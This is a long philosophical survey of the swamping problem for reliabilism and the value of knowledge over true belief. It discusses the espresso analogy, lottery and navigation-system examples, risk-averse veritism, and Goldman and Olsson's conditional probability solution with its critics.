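Stability generally gives knowledge an advantage, at least among people who respond to evidence and remember where their beliefs came from, but not when a mere true belief would last just as long. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, make this point about the visitor at the door. If his true belief isn't knowledge but would survive reflection, he will take offence just as surely as a visitor who knows you are in. His belief might even be the better predictor, since a visitor who knows could forget or talk himself out of it. One could object that this explains his behaviour by later events, but Magnus and Cohen reply that whatever will make his belief survive is already there when he knocks.

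McGlynn's (2008) blog post *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?* raises a similar problem about the burglar. Williamson thinks that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. To fill in the case, suppose the owner tossed a coin that morning to decide whether to take the diamond to the bank, and left it at home because of how the coin landed. The burglar has good evidence that the diamond is there, but he could easily have been wrong. He will find no sign of the coin toss in the house, so he has no more reason to leave early than a burglar who knows. A commenter on the post objected that a belief that could easily have been false must have something else wrong with it, which would usually come to light. That is often so, but it need not come to light before morning. Philosophers who think the burglar does know, despite the coin toss, can avoid this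 example, but they would still have to answer the example of the visitor.

The same is true of the country doctor who diagnoses malaria from muddy boots. If a patient mentions that he borrowed his boots, she may drop a correct diagnosis that her colleague with the microscope would have kept. But if she has thirty years of records behind her, one pair of borrowed boots doesn't worry her, and the road stays unpaved, then her belief that this patient has malaria will survive the same doubts as her colleague's and last through the same course of treatment. In that case, if she still lacks something that her colleague has, it must be something other than stability.

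## The argument that truth leaves reliability nothing to add

A reliabilist who gives up on stability could still say that a true belief is better for having come from a reliable process, whatever happens to it afterwards. In the late 1990s several philosophers argued that this can't be right. Their argument is called the swamping argument because the value of a belief's truth seems to swamp any value in its reliable origin.

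Jones (1997), in *Why Do We Value Knowledge?*, directed this argument against epistemic instrumentalism, his term for the view that the goal of forming beliefs is to have true ones and that justification is a means to this goal. Reliabilism was his main example. "We value the better method, because we value truth," he wrote, but he argued that this gives us no reason to prefer true beliefs from the better method to true beliefs from a worse one. Richard Swinburne made essentially the same point in 1999. He agreed that it is good for our beliefs to come from reliable processes, since they will then probably be true, but he could not see why this would make a belief that is in fact true more worth having.

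Goldman and Olsson set out the argument like this:

1. Knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process.
2. If a belief is true, coming from a reliable process does not make it worth more.
3. So knowledge is worth no more than true belief that comes from an unreliable process.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who thinks that knowledge is worth more has to reject a premise. Most critics have rejected the first, and reliabilism with it. A reliabilist could reply that the first premise leaves out the condition that excludes Gettier cases, which might supply the missing value. Goldman and Olsson don't want to rely on this reply, because reliability is the central idea of their theory and it would be unfortunate if it added nothing. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, adds that if a reliable origin gives a true belief no extra value, it is hard to see why the absence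 of Gettier-style luck should give it any. The reliabilist's defense therefore depends largely on rejecting the second premise.

### Espresso

The best-known defence of the second premise compares a reliable belief-forming process to a reliable espresso machine. *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (Zagzebski 2003) points out that a reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good. A tap that drips reliably is not good, because nobody wants the drips. Reliability therefore gets all its value from what it produces. A good cup of espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and likewise a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable process.

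Pritchard asks whether you would pay more for one of two identical cups of coffee because it came from a better machine. You presumably wouldn't if you were sure they were equally delicious. But if you hadn't tasted either, you would have an excellent reason to pay more for the one from the better machine.

Zagzebski draws two conclusions. The first is that truth plus a reliable source of truth cannot explain the value of knowledge. Reliabilists have at different times located reliability in processes, in faculties such as memory and eyesight, and in the whole person, but she thinks the choice makes no difference if the only good thing about the source is that it tends to produce true beliefs.

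Her second moral is that it isn't enough for the source to be valuable in some other way. If the espresso machine were a beautiful antique, it would be worth having even if it never made another cup, but the coffee wouldn't taste any better. Alvin Plantinga's theory, on which knowledge has to come from properly functioning faculties, has the same problem. Proper function is good for the faculties to have, but Zagzebski sees no reason why it should make the belief better. She concludes that philosophers should stop thinking of beliefs as products. She herself compares believing to acting, since the motive behind an act can make the act better.

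The second moral is less secure than the first. Zagzebski allows that a cause sometimes passes value on to its effect, and people do care where some things came from. The coffee comparison is persuasive because it asks us to care only about taste. As Goldman and Olsson observe, it carries over to belief only if truth is the only thing that matters in inquiry. This assumption is veritism, the view that true belief is the only basic epistemic good and that other epistemic goods matter as means to it.

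### Beauty, lottery tickets and gold

Kvanvig, who gave the swamping problem its name, argued for it in a different way. Goldman and Olsson reconstruct his argument in four steps:

1. Knowledge is true belief that comes from a process that normally produces true beliefs.
2. To come from such a process is just to be likely to be true.
3. A true belief that is likely to be true is worth no more than a true belief.
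4. So knowledge, as reliabilists understand it, is worth no more than true belief.

He supports the third step with a comparison to art. Being likely to be beautiful is a good feature in a painting you haven't seen, since it gives you some hope that it is. But a beautiful painting isn't more beautiful because it was likely to be.

Goldman and Olsson reject the second step because a belief can be likely to be true without coming from a reliable source. The smoker's belief about lung cancer, which he got from his tea leaves, is an example. Kvanvig could probably repair the argument with the weaker claim that a reliable origin is worth having because it makes truth likely. He could then say the same about a reliable origin as he says about the painting.

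Their other objection is more serious. Kvanvig relies on a general principle that if the value of one property is parasitic on the value of another, having both is worth no more than having the second alone. Goldman and Olsson offer a choice between two options:

- (A) a thousand dollars;
- (B) a thousand dollars and a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning another thousand.

The chance of getting a thousand dollars is valuable only because a thousand dollars is valuable, so Kvanvig's principle implies that (B) is no better than (A). That is absurd, because the ticket is worth a hundred dollars on average.

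They contrast this with a lump of gold in a bank's safe-deposit box. The bank gives the owner a certificate that says the gold is hers and insures it. The certificate has a kind of value, but all of it comes from the gold, so adding the two values would count the same wealth twice. The lottery ticket is different because it gives a chance of a *second* thousand dollars, which (A) doesn't include. Goldman and Olsson think a correct principle would have to be about particular instances of a good, such as this gold or that thousand dollars, but they don't try to state one.

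Dutant (2013), in *In Defence of Swamping*, proposes a principle that, slightly simplified, says that if one state of affairs is valuable at a particular time only as a means to another, then the two together are worth no more than the second alone. This gives the right result for both the certificate, which is a means to keeping the gold she already owns, and the lottery ticket, which is a means to money she doesn't yet have and would add nothing once she had been paid.

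With this repair the argument still applies to beliefs. If a belief's reliable origin is valuable only as a means to its being true, and the belief is true, the origin is like the certificate. If the origin is also valuable because it helps the person get other true beliefs, it is more like the ticket. Kvanvig later put the point more cautiously in *The Swamping Problem Redux*. He traces the problem to the fact that value isn't always additive, so adding something of value to a true belief may not make it more valuable. This claim is harder to dispute, but it doesn't show that knowledge is worth no more than true belief.

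### Internalists have the problem too

Since the second premise depends on veritism, it should also cause trouble for veritists who aren't reliabilists. Pritchard restates the argument without mentioning reliability at all:

1. If a property of a thing is valuable only as a means to some further good, and the thing already has that good, then the property adds no value to it.
2. The epistemic properties of a belief, such as being justified, are valuable only as a means to its being true.
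3. So knowledge is worth no more than mere true belief.

Zagzebski's example is Laurence BonJour, an internalist. In 1985 he wrote that the basic role of justification is as a means to truth, and that if it didn't make true beliefs more likely it would be "of dubious worth". On his view, a person must be able to recognise her own justification, but this isn't what makes it valuable. Suppose someone has carefully worked out that the last train leaves at ten, and it does. If her reasoning was valuable only because it made a true belief likely, it is hard to see what it adds once she has the true belief.

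Zagzebski thinks the traditional account of knowledge as justified true belief escapes this argument, because good reasons justify a belief as well as cause it. This helps only if justification is valuable for more than making truth likely, which BonJour denied. Aikin left externalists to answer Sartwell's claim that justification matters only as a means to truth, but the claim is therefore a problem for some internalists too.

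Pritchard doesn't think the argument should worry veritists. Their view is about epistemic value, so the argument can show only that knowledge has no more *epistemic* value than true belief. Something can be good of its kind without being good overall, just as a flea can be big for a flea without being a big thing. Knowledge could still be worth more than true belief because it has practical advantages or matters to a good life in some other way.

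This is a fair reply to the charge that veritism makes knowledge pointless. But it means accepting that William, who was confident that his coin would land tails, was intellectually as well off as someone who knew it would. It also leaves the practical advantages of knowledge unexplained, since Socrates had already pointed out that a guide with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get you there just as a guide who knows the road will.

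Jones drew a milder conclusion than Zagzebski. As Patton (2024) explains in *The Value of Knowledge and its Problems*, Jones thought the argument showed that instrumentalism was incomplete, not false. People might value knowledge for features it usually has but doesn't need to have. Jones enjoyed the fair because it was fun, even though a ride had sometimes made him sick. Similarly, someone who knows a thing usually understands why she believes it, and people like having beliefs they can monitor. So a theory of what knowledge is may not have to explain why people value it.

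### If false beliefs gain nothing either

In 2012, Carter and Jarvis attacked the principle behind the argument by applying it to failures as well as successes. Dutant reports their example of a lottery with a boat as the prize. On Thursday your ticket is worth something because it might win you the boat. On Friday you win and take the boat home, and the ticket is now worthless. If you had lost, it would have been just as worthless, since having an old ticket and no boat is no better than having no boat.

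Carter and Jarvis argue that anyone who accepts the principle when a means has achieved its end should also accept it when it has not. If justification is valuable only as a means to truth, it then adds nothing to a true belief or a false one. Every belief is true or false, so justification never makes a belief more valuable. They find this conclusion absurd and reject the principle.

Dutant replies that the argument is missing a step. Even if justification is valuable only as a means to truth, it doesn't follow that it is valuable only as a means to the truth of this belief at this moment. Similarly, even if money is valuable only as a means to happiness, it can be useful for more than making its owner happy right now. Someone could therefore keep the principle and say that justification helps with other or later beliefs.

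Dutant illustrates a problem with saying this by describing a demon who gives you four hundred good beliefs whenever you form a false belief about pelicans. Forming false beliefs about pelicans would then be an excellent way to get good beliefs, but it seems wrong to call the false beliefs themselves good. If this example persuades us that a belief isn't epistemically better for helping us get other beliefs, the missing step looks more plausible. Dutant thinks we could then accept that a belief's properties never give it epistemic value as a means.

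That is less absurd than it sounds. An old lottery ticket can be worthless even though there was reason to want it before the draw. Similarly, the justification for a belief that has turned out false could be worthless even though there was reason to want justified beliefs before finding out which ones were true.

Carter and Jarvis also offered direct counterexamples. A winning ticket stays valuable until you claim the boat, but Dutant replies that you don't have the boat until then. They also said that a losing ticket has value for you until you hear the result. Dutant thinks it only seems to. He compares it to the pins that an employee sticks into a doll of his boss. If the pins don't work, they were never a means of hurting the boss, even when the employee thought they were. And if someone tells you that your ticket lost, you don't complain that she has destroyed its value. Their example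 of the well-maintained home, which seems better than one that is merely pleasant, confuses the present with the future. Good maintenance today makes the home pleasant tomorrow, and by Dutant's principle it can still add value today because tomorrow hasn't come.

Dutant suggests his own solution, based on the difference between real and apparent value. In an example from Christian Piller, a lottery has been drawn but nobody has announced the result. You can have a large pile of tickets or a small one, and the winning ticket happens to be in the small pile. The small pile is better, but you ought to take the large one because, as far as you can tell, it is more likely to contain the winner. Dutant thinks there may similarly be a sense in which people ought to believe only what they know. Someone who knows would then be believing as she should, which could make her belief look more valuable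 than a lucky guess even though it isn't.

So Dutant accepts that the swamping argument may be sound and tries to explain why its conclusion seems wrong. The comparison doesn't quite fit, though. Once you learn where the winning ticket was, you will still think it was sensible to take the large pile, but wish you had taken the small one. But people who find out that a guess was right usually still think it would have been better to know.

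### Princess Diana's dress

Brogaard (2006), in *Can Virtue Reliabilism Explain the Value of Knowledge?*, challenges Zagzebski's second moral, that a valuable source doesn't make its product more valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brogaard thinks Zagzebski and others rely on a "Moorean" view of value, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, on which two things with the same intrinsic properties must be equally valuable. Intrinsic properties are those a thing has in itself, such as its shape, and don't include its history or its relations to other things.

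The standard counterexample is Princess Diana's dress, which people value for its own sake more than they value an exact replica. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argued that a thing's history can give it this kind of final value, and Brogaard thinks a valuable source can do the same for a true belief.

The example is a good reply to the general claim that a source can't pass on value. It is less helpful to a simple reliabilist, because people care about Diana for reasons unrelated to producing good dresses. If a dressmaker who usually makes good dresses and one who just got lucky made identical dresses, few people would value the first one's dress more for its own sake. The example therefore seems to help only those who think a belief's source is valuable for some reason other than its reliability.

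Sylvan (2018), in *Veritism Unswamped*, makes a similar point about watches. A good Rolex sells for more than an equally good Casio because a Rolex is a status symbol and has a higher resale value. Without these advantages, it would be irrational to prefer the Rolex just because Rolex makes good watches more reliably.

### Can the odds still matter after the draw?

Pettigrew (2018), in *A veritist's reply to the Swamping Problem*, takes the swamping argument to depend on what he calls Chance Neutrality, following Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley. This is the principle that once something has happened, the chance that it would happen makes no difference to its value. For example, a winning ticket from a lottery of ten tickets seems to be worth exactly as much as a winning ticket from a lottery of a hundred with the same prize, although the first was more likely to win. One way to defend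 veritism is to deny Chance Neutrality.

Chance Neutrality is surprisingly strong. Stefánsson and Bradley combine it with two standard assumptions:

- the value of a prospect is the average of the values of the ways it might turn out, weighted by how likely you think they are; and
- your confidence should match the chances when you know them.

Together, these three assumptions imply that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their chances. But many people prefer £20 for certain to a coin toss for £100 or nothing, which pays £50 on average. Diminishing returns might explain this, since a person's fifth £20 may matter less to her than her first. Pettigrew thinks that someone who values every pound equally can still rationally prefer the £20 because she dislikes risk. If he is right, at least one of the assumptions must be false, and he rejects Chance Neutrality.

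He then works out what a risk-averse person might think a belief is worth. Let *c* be the chance that the belief would be true, given the way she formed it. Let *R* be the value of a true belief that was certain to be true, *W* the value of a false belief that was certain to be false, and *a* a measure of how much she dislikes risk. On one version of his proposal,

- a true belief is worth *R*(1 − *a* + *ac*);
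- a false belief is worth *W*(1 + *ac*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *R* is 10, *W* is 2 and *a* is 0.5. A true belief that had a 90 per cent chance of being true is worth 9.5, while a lucky one that had a 20 per cent chance is worth 6. A justified false belief is also worth more than an unjustified one, 2.9 compared with 2.2, even though truth is still the only fundamental source of value.

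The proposal shows that a veritist can consistently value reliably formed true beliefs more highly, but not that she should. Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which Pettigrew adapts, keeps Chance Neutrality and rejects the averaging assumption instead. So we can allow people to dislike risk without saying that £100 they have won is worth less than £100 that was certain all along. The result about false beliefs also requires *W* to be greater than zero. If being wrong has negative value, as many people would think, the same formula makes a justified false belief worse than an unjustified one.

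In *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, Goldberg (2023) appeals instead to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, which concern how things could have gone. He at least looks for the extra value in the belief itself. But critics can ask whether we care about those properties only because they make truth likely.

### Caring about the truth

Sylvan accepts the first premise of Pritchard's version but rejects the second. He is a veritist, but he denies that everything else of epistemic value must be a means to truth. Appreciating beauty, for example, is good because beauty is good, even though looking at a painting with pleasure doesn't make the world more beautiful. He borrows Thomas Hurka's principle that if something is good for its own sake, proper ways of valuing it are also good for their own sake. He adds that actions and beliefs can be better because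 they express that valuing.

He imagines Alice doing something kind because she cares about kindness, and Beatrice doing the same thing as a publicity stunt. Alice's action seems better. Her concern for kindness is good only because kindness is good, but it still makes her action better than Beatrice's equally kind one. Being likely to be beautiful adds nothing to a painting that is already beautiful, but caring about a good can add value because it isn't a way of making that good likely.

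Sylvan says the same about belief. A person values accuracy in her thinking if she is disposed to believe things only when her evidence makes them likely to be true. On this account, a justified belief is better than a guess because it expresses this respect for accuracy, even if the belief is false. Similarly, someone who tries to help and fails through bad luck has still done better than someone who only wanted attention, whereas a vile cup of coffee is no better for coming from a machine that usually makes good coffee.

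It also gives Sylvan a reason to distinguish knowledge from getting things right by luck. Doris buys her friend Jim *The Man Who Fell to Earth* because a reliable source told her, wrongly, that he likes the director, Nicolas Roeg. Jim loves it because he has recently become obsessed with its star, David Bowie. Elise buys him the same film because she knows about this obsession. Both care about finding Jim a good present, but only Elise succeeds because she is sensitive to what he would like, and Sylvan thinks this makes her action slightly better.

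This is the most promising of the replies, but simple reliabilists can't use it, as Sylvan concedes in *Truth Monism Without Teleology*. A process can be reliable without the person caring whether her beliefs are true. The reply also doesn't obviously show what is wrong with diagnosing malaria from muddy boots, because the country doctor may care about accuracy as much as her colleague and may have checked her method against years of records.

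In *All swamping, no problem*, Bjelde (2019) argues that Sylvan doesn't entirely escape the problem, because instrumentalism isn't its only source. Pettigrew's statement of the argument helps to show why, since it doesn't mention means. If truth alone determines a belief's fundamental value, any difference in value between two true beliefs seems to need a second fundamental source. Sylvan can answer that respect for accuracy is valuable only because accuracy is. That is enough to make his view a form of veritism if "fundamental" means that the value of truth explains all other epistemic value, but not if it means that two equally true beliefs must be equally valuable.

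Bjelde prefers evidence monism, a theory on which the basic epistemic good is presumably believing in line with the evidence. He offers it as a counterexample to Carter and Jarvis, who thought the swamping principle was a problem whatever the basic good is. If evidence is what matters, justification isn't a means to something else, so the principle doesn't imply that it's worthless. But the theory also seems to have the awkward consequence that someone misled by excellent evidence would be no worse off epistemically than someone led to the truth by equally good evidence.

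### Before the truth is known

Even if the swamping argument is sound, it shows only that a reliable source adds nothing to the worth of a single belief that we already know to be true. Socrates told Meno that the second guide's opinion was right. A traveller choosing a guide at the crossroads isn't told which guide is right, so she should prefer the one who is usually right. Jones agreed that if one method gives true beliefs 51 per cent of the time and another 49 per cent, we should use the first.

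The argument also concerns only one belief at a time. Suppose two doctors each diagnose malaria, one by a method that is usually right and the other by guessing, and a blood test confirms both diagnoses. If the patients get the same treatment, it no longer matters to them which doctor they saw. But it matters considerably to patients still waiting for a diagnosis, because the first doctor is more likely to diagnose them correctly.

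## Reliability and the beliefs still to come

People rarely ask a source only one question. A driver whose navigation system has sent her down the right road at one junction usually has other junctions ahead of her, and she needs it to be right about those too. Goldman and Olsson build a defence of reliabilism on this. They argue that someone who knows a thing is more likely to go on to have other true beliefs of a similar kind than someone who merely believes it truly. They call this the conditional probability solution. In symbols,

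P(further true beliefs | S knows that *p*) > P(further true beliefs | S believes *p* truly but does not know it).

The bar means "given that". The probabilities are objective, so they don't depend on what S thinks of her own chances. "Knows" is used here in the simple reliabilist sense of having a true belief that came from a reliable process.

Olsson accepts both premises of the swamping argument, including that a reliable origin adds nothing to the worth of a true belief, but he denies that the conclusion follows, because the premise is about a belief and the conclusion is about knowledge. For a reliabilist, knowing something means having a true belief and having used a reliable method. Olsson thinks this whole state can be worth more than a true belief alone, even if the belief itself is worth no more.

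### Two forks on the road to Larissa

Goldman and Olsson imagine that you are driving to Larissa with only the car's navigation system to guide you. The road forks twice, and you will arrive on time only if you choose correctly at both forks. In one situation the system is reliable, and in the other it is unreliable. In both, it correctly tells you to turn right at the first fork, so you have a true belief either way. On the simple reliabilist view, you have knowledge only if the system is reliable. You are also better off with the reliable system, because it is more likely to be right at the second fork.

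Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that a reliable system is right 95 per cent of the time, an unreliable one is right 50 per cent of the time, and the answers at different forks are independent. After one correct answer, the next will be correct with probability 0.95 if the system is reliable and 0.5 if it is unreliable. The chance of getting the next two forks both right is about 0.90 with the reliable system and 0.25 with the unreliable one.

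A driver who doesn't know which system she has can still learn something from the first answer. Suppose she starts with even odds that her system is reliable. The chance that it is reliable and gets the first fork right is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the chance that it is unreliable and gets it right is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A correct first answer therefore raises the probability that she has the reliable system from 0.5 to 0.475/0.725, or about 0.655. The probability that the second answer will be correct is then 0.655 × 0.95 + 0.345 × 0.5, or about 0.79, up from 0.725 before the first fork. That is a modest increase compared with the 0.95 she would have if the first answer was correct because the system is reliable.

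All this assumes that the driver will use the system again and that it will go on working. Goldman and Olsson name four conditions, which they think usually hold:

- *Non-uniqueness*: similar problems come up again.
- *Cross-temporal access*: a method that was available once is usually available later.
- *Learning*: people tend to reuse a method that has caused them no trouble.
- *Generality*: reliable methods tend to stay reliable when the situation changes only a little.

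How large the benefit is depends on how likely these conditions are to hold. If each of the first three holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the driver will use the same system on a similar problem only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The reliable system's advantage of 0.45 at the next fork then shrinks to about 0.23, assuming that in the remaining cases her chances are the same whichever system she used before.

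The country doctor who diagnoses malaria from muddy boots easily meets the first three conditions, since feverish patients keep coming and they keep wearing boots. Whether she meets the fourth depends on whether the council paves the road. Suppose her diagnoses are right 95 per cent of the time while the road is unpaved, but would be no better than a coin toss if it were paved. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the council will pave it before the next patient arrives, her next diagnosis has a 90.5 per cent chance of being right, compared with 95 per cent for an equally accurate colleague with a microscope. But if the road is certain to stay unpaved, the two doctors have the same prospects, and the conditional probability solution gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

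### Questions that never come up again

Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, imagines a dying man who wonders whether his son ever loved him. The son did love him. It seems better for the father to learn this from someone reliable than to believe it because a well-meaning friend guessed, even though he will never face a similar question and will die before his belief can lead to anything else.

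Goldman and Olsson accept that knowledge has no extra value of this kind when their conditions fail. They describe such a case when arguing against a rival theory, in which someone acquires a new skill, uses it once to learn something, and immediately loses it to a stroke. They reply, as Olsson does about stability, that a generalisation can hold despite some exceptions. Philosophers disagree about whether this is good enough. Swinburne thought knowledge was better "almost always", while Wayne Riggs and Kvanvig wanted an answer that covers every case.

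Even if exceptions are acceptable, the deathbed case raises another problem. If knowledge were worth more only because of later beliefs, we would expect people to lose interest in it when no more beliefs will follow, but they don't seem to. Perhaps the example is a little unfair, since a friend who offers a guess as though he knew is deceiving a dying man, and the deception may be what bothers us.

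Isaac Levi objected more radically that inquirers don't care now whether they will have true beliefs later. Olsson answers with the example of a traveller who has three junctions to pass and takes on a local guide at the first. The guide correctly says to turn right and offers to come along. A friend then tells the traveller that the guide is right this time, but only by luck. If Levi were correct, the traveller should find this irrelevant, but he would probably look for another guide.

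### The device or the belief

The friend's warning, though, is about the guide rather than the traveller's belief that he should turn right. Several critics have thought that the conditional probability solution attributes value to the wrong thing. A good guide or navigation system will help at the next junction, and a person can have either without having used it yet.

Erik Carlson asked Olsson what the present belief adds. Suppose one person has a true belief and a reliable method that she didn't use to form it, while another formed her true belief with that method. If both have the method available next time, their prospects of forming true beliefs look the same. Olsson replies that using the method makes a difference because of the learning condition: people tend to repeat what they did before, so the person who used the reliable method is more likely to use it again.

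Joachim Horvath raised a similar problem by asking what would have happened if a person who knows something had merely believed it truly. Suppose she knows it because she saw it. If she had merely believed it truly, she would most likely have heard it from an unreliable acquaintance. Her eyes would still have been just as good for answering later questions. Olsson answers that she would then probably ask the acquaintance again. If she did so 70 per cent of the time and used her eyes otherwise, and he is right half the time while her eyes are right 95 per cent of the time, her chance of a true belief on the next question would be about 0.64. That is still well below 0.95, so the reply works as long as people tend to return to sources they have used before.

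Goldman and Olsson's account makes the present belief look like evidence about the person's habits and equipment. Dutant objects that they have confused a means with a symptom. If a drug usually makes people vomit, then your vomiting makes it more probable that you took the drug, but vomiting is not a way of taking it. Similarly, having formed a true belief reliably is a sign that you are disposed to form beliefs reliably. The disposition will produce the later beliefs, so Dutant thinks the value should go to it.

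He also has a more technical objection. An old lottery ticket is worthless whatever its chances once were, so a theory of this kind should use current chances. By the time the driver has her belief, its origin is settled. Whatever has already happened has probability one, and supposing that it happened can't change any other probability. So if the driver does know the way, her chance of being right at the second fork is the same whether we condition on her knowing or only on her having a true belief. This shows that the inequality is not about her chances at that moment, but the objection seems less damaging than the first, because we can still compare two drivers, one with each kind of system, whose chances at the second fork are 0.95 and 0.5.

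Markus Werning made a point close to Dutant's, that raising the probability of something good isn't the same as being a means to it. Olsson agrees, and says that the extra value of knowledge is "indicator value" rather than instrumental value. People call medical test results good because they indicate good health, even though the results don't make the patient healthy.

People do talk this way, but indicator value seems to disappear as easily as the value of a reliable origin did. A healthy patient gains nothing from a test that confirms her health, except that she can stop worrying. Similarly, suppose two drivers take the right road at every fork on the way to Larissa, one using a reliable system and the other using an unreliable one that was lucky each time. The first driver's knowledge at the first fork indicated that more true beliefs were coming, but the second driver got just as many.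 If true beliefs are all that matter in the end, the first driver's knowledge gave her nothing extra.

A related objection is that a reliably formed false belief indicates future true beliefs just as well. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has the same chance of being right at the second fork even if it was wrong at the first. Olsson points out that a wrong answer might lead to a dead end and discourage the driver from using the system again. More importantly, he says, a true belief has a value of its own that a false one lacks, so knowledge has more value in total. This answers the objection well, but it confirms that the driver's prospects improve because the system is reliable, and that the truth of her present belief contributes only by keeping her from abandoning a good system.

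Sometimes a piece of knowledge does itself lead to further true beliefs. Dutant mentions someone who learns that there is an apple in a basket by seeing it, and so also learns the apple's colour and shape. A lucky guesser would get only the one belief. The value here is plainly instrumental, but it depends on how the person came to know. If a colleague had just told her about the apple, she would have known it was there without learning its colour or shape.

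### Who uses a method again?

The learning condition has caused the most argument. Goldman and Olsson explained it by saying that a driver whose system has worked once has "reason to believe that it should work again" and decides to rely on it. But reliabilists are externalists, who think that animals and small children can know things without any views about their methods. If only those who can reflect on their methods get the benefits of knowledge, reliabilism explains the value of knowledge for rather few of those it counts as knowers.

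Olsson replied that "use" needn't involve reflection, since a cat can use its teeth to clean its claws. Olsson and Jönsson (2011), in *Kinds of Learning and the Likelihood of Future True Beliefs*, develop this into a weak version of the condition, on which people are disposed to reuse a method unless it has proved unsuccessful. A creature could satisfy this just because responding in the old way is usually easier than trying something new. It need not keep a record of successes or be able to tell reliable methods from unreliable ones. Even dropping a method may not require reflection. Small children assume that an unfamiliar word names something they don't yet have a word for, and they later give up this rule without deciding to, though Olsson and Jönsson admit that this may be because the children mature and not because the rule fails.

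Jäger (2011), in *Reliability and Future True Belief*, argues that the weak condition is false of ordinary adults. A hiker who has lost her map comes to a fork in the trail, guesses, and happens to get it right. She won't guess on her next hike if she has a map and compass, because she knows that guessing is a bad method even when it works. People also drop good methods for better ones. Jäger's Tom is driving to Larissa with a fairly reliable navigation system. He stops, opens a birthday present, finds a better system inside, and switches. Jäger concludes that whether people reuse a method depends on what they believe about it and about the alternatives, and that reliabilists should admit this. They could keep their externalist account of what knowledge is and accept that knowledge's extra value depends partly on people's beliefs about their methods.

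This seems a reasonable settlement, but the hiker also raises a problem that goes beyond internalism. The conditional probability solution works only if the lucky guesser does worse next time. If she switches to a map, she will do as well as someone who used a map all along. On the earlier figures, a driver who guesses correctly at the first fork and then switches to the reliable system with probability *s* has a chance of 0.5 + 0.45*s* at the second. When *s* is 1, her chance is 0.95 and knowledge has no advantage left. So the solution works best for people who are slow to notice that their methods are bad. Olsson's argument about stability requires nearly the opposite, that people discover which sources are unreliable and give up the beliefs they got from them. He regards the two accounts as complementary, and perhaps they are, since a driver who discovers that her system is bad may lose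 a true belief but get better ones in future, while one who never discovers it keeps the true belief and goes on making mistakes.

Jäger's main counterexample also involves a change of method. You will pass five crossroads on the way to Larissa. In one scenario, you use a reliable system, which is right at the first two and wrong at the other three. In the other, you guess correctly at the first two, buy a much better system at a service station, and get the rest right. You end up with fewer true beliefs in the scenario where you formed your first two reliably.

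Olsson and Jönsson objected to an earlier version of this example on the grounds that an unprovoked switch from guessing to the new system violates the learning condition. They then improved the example. A driver has a faulty system and can afford only a moderately good replacement. If she keeps the faulty one until it breaks down completely, her insurance company will give her an excellent one. She already knows the old system is bad, so changing it doesn't violate the condition, but she will do better in the long run by not buying the reliable replacement now. They say such cases don't matter because their claim is statistical: on the whole, people who form true beliefs reliably go on to have more of them.

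Jäger fairly asks for statistics, since Olsson and Jönsson don't offer any. He also says that the original claim was that using a reliable method always raises the probability of later true beliefs when the four conditions hold, and one odd case would refute that. But the solution doesn't need so strong a claim. It can explain why people prize knowledge as long as drivers with good systems usually do better, and insurance policies that reward people for keeping a bad system are presumably rare. Jäger ends by suggesting a fifth condition, that using the reliable method now doesn't prevent the person from using a better one later.

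Fourteen years after the original paper, Olsson and four colleagues returned to the missing evidence in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem* (Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues, 2023). They concede that Goldman and Olsson had neither shown that their conditions were acceptable to externalists nor given detailed evidence that the conditions normally hold. Drawing on cognitive science, they interpret the four conditions as describing what it is for an organism to be epistemically adapted to its environment. This applies to any creature with belief-like states, whether or not it can think about its methods. A squirrel that finds its buried nuts by remembering where they are in relation to a tree could meet all four conditions: it gets hungry again, the tree is still there, it looks in the same way, and the method still works.

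If this is right, it largely answers the complaint that the conditions are too intellectual. It also makes their often holding less surprising, since a creature whose environment never repeated itself would have little use for memory, and it suggests that they will fail when the environment changes faster than the creature's habits. But it doesn't answer the complaint about means and symptoms. Being well adapted will help the squirrel find its next nut, but its true belief about this one is still only a sign that it is well adapted.

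### Valuing the process for its own sake

Goldman and Olsson offer a second proposal, which Goldman prefers, to explain why some people think knowledge is *always* better than mere true belief, even when the knowledge leads to nothing further.

The proposal distinguishes a type of thing from its instances. If things of one type regularly cause something good, people come to value the type as a means, and then value every instance of it, including those that cause nothing good. For example, having money often leads to pleasure or satisfaction, so people regard having it as valuable even when the owner never spends it or spends it on things that make him miserable. Similarly, people could value an instance of a reliable process because reliable processes generally lead to true beliefs.

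Dennis Whitcomb showed that a type of process being valuable as a means is not enough to make its results more valuable. Aspirin usually cures headaches, so taking it is valuable as a means. But if two worlds were exactly alike, except that your headache went away because of an aspirin in one and by itself in the other, you would have no reason to prefer the world with the aspirin. If a cure isn't better for having come from a good type of medicine, it is hard to see why a true belief should be better for having come from a good type of process.

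Goldman and Olsson agree that the value of a means does not usually add to the value of what it produces. They suggest that it can do so when people come to value the means for its own sake, a change they call value autonomization. They give the example of good motives. People may originally have valued the desire to help others because it leads to helpful actions. Now they value it even when the attempt to help goes wrong, and they think a kind act from a good motive is better than the same act from a bad one. If people have come to value reliable processes in the same way, a true belief together with the reliable process that caused it would be worth more than the true belief alone.

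It would help to know why people come to value motives for their own sake but not aspirin. People have relied on aspirin for over a century and still value it only for its effects, so regular usefulness can't be enough to cause this change. One difference is that motives reveal something about a person's character. Reliable processes such as good eyesight don't, so motives are a poor model for them. Goldman and Olsson describe autonomization as a psychological hypothesis and acknowledge that it has no rigorous empirical support yet.

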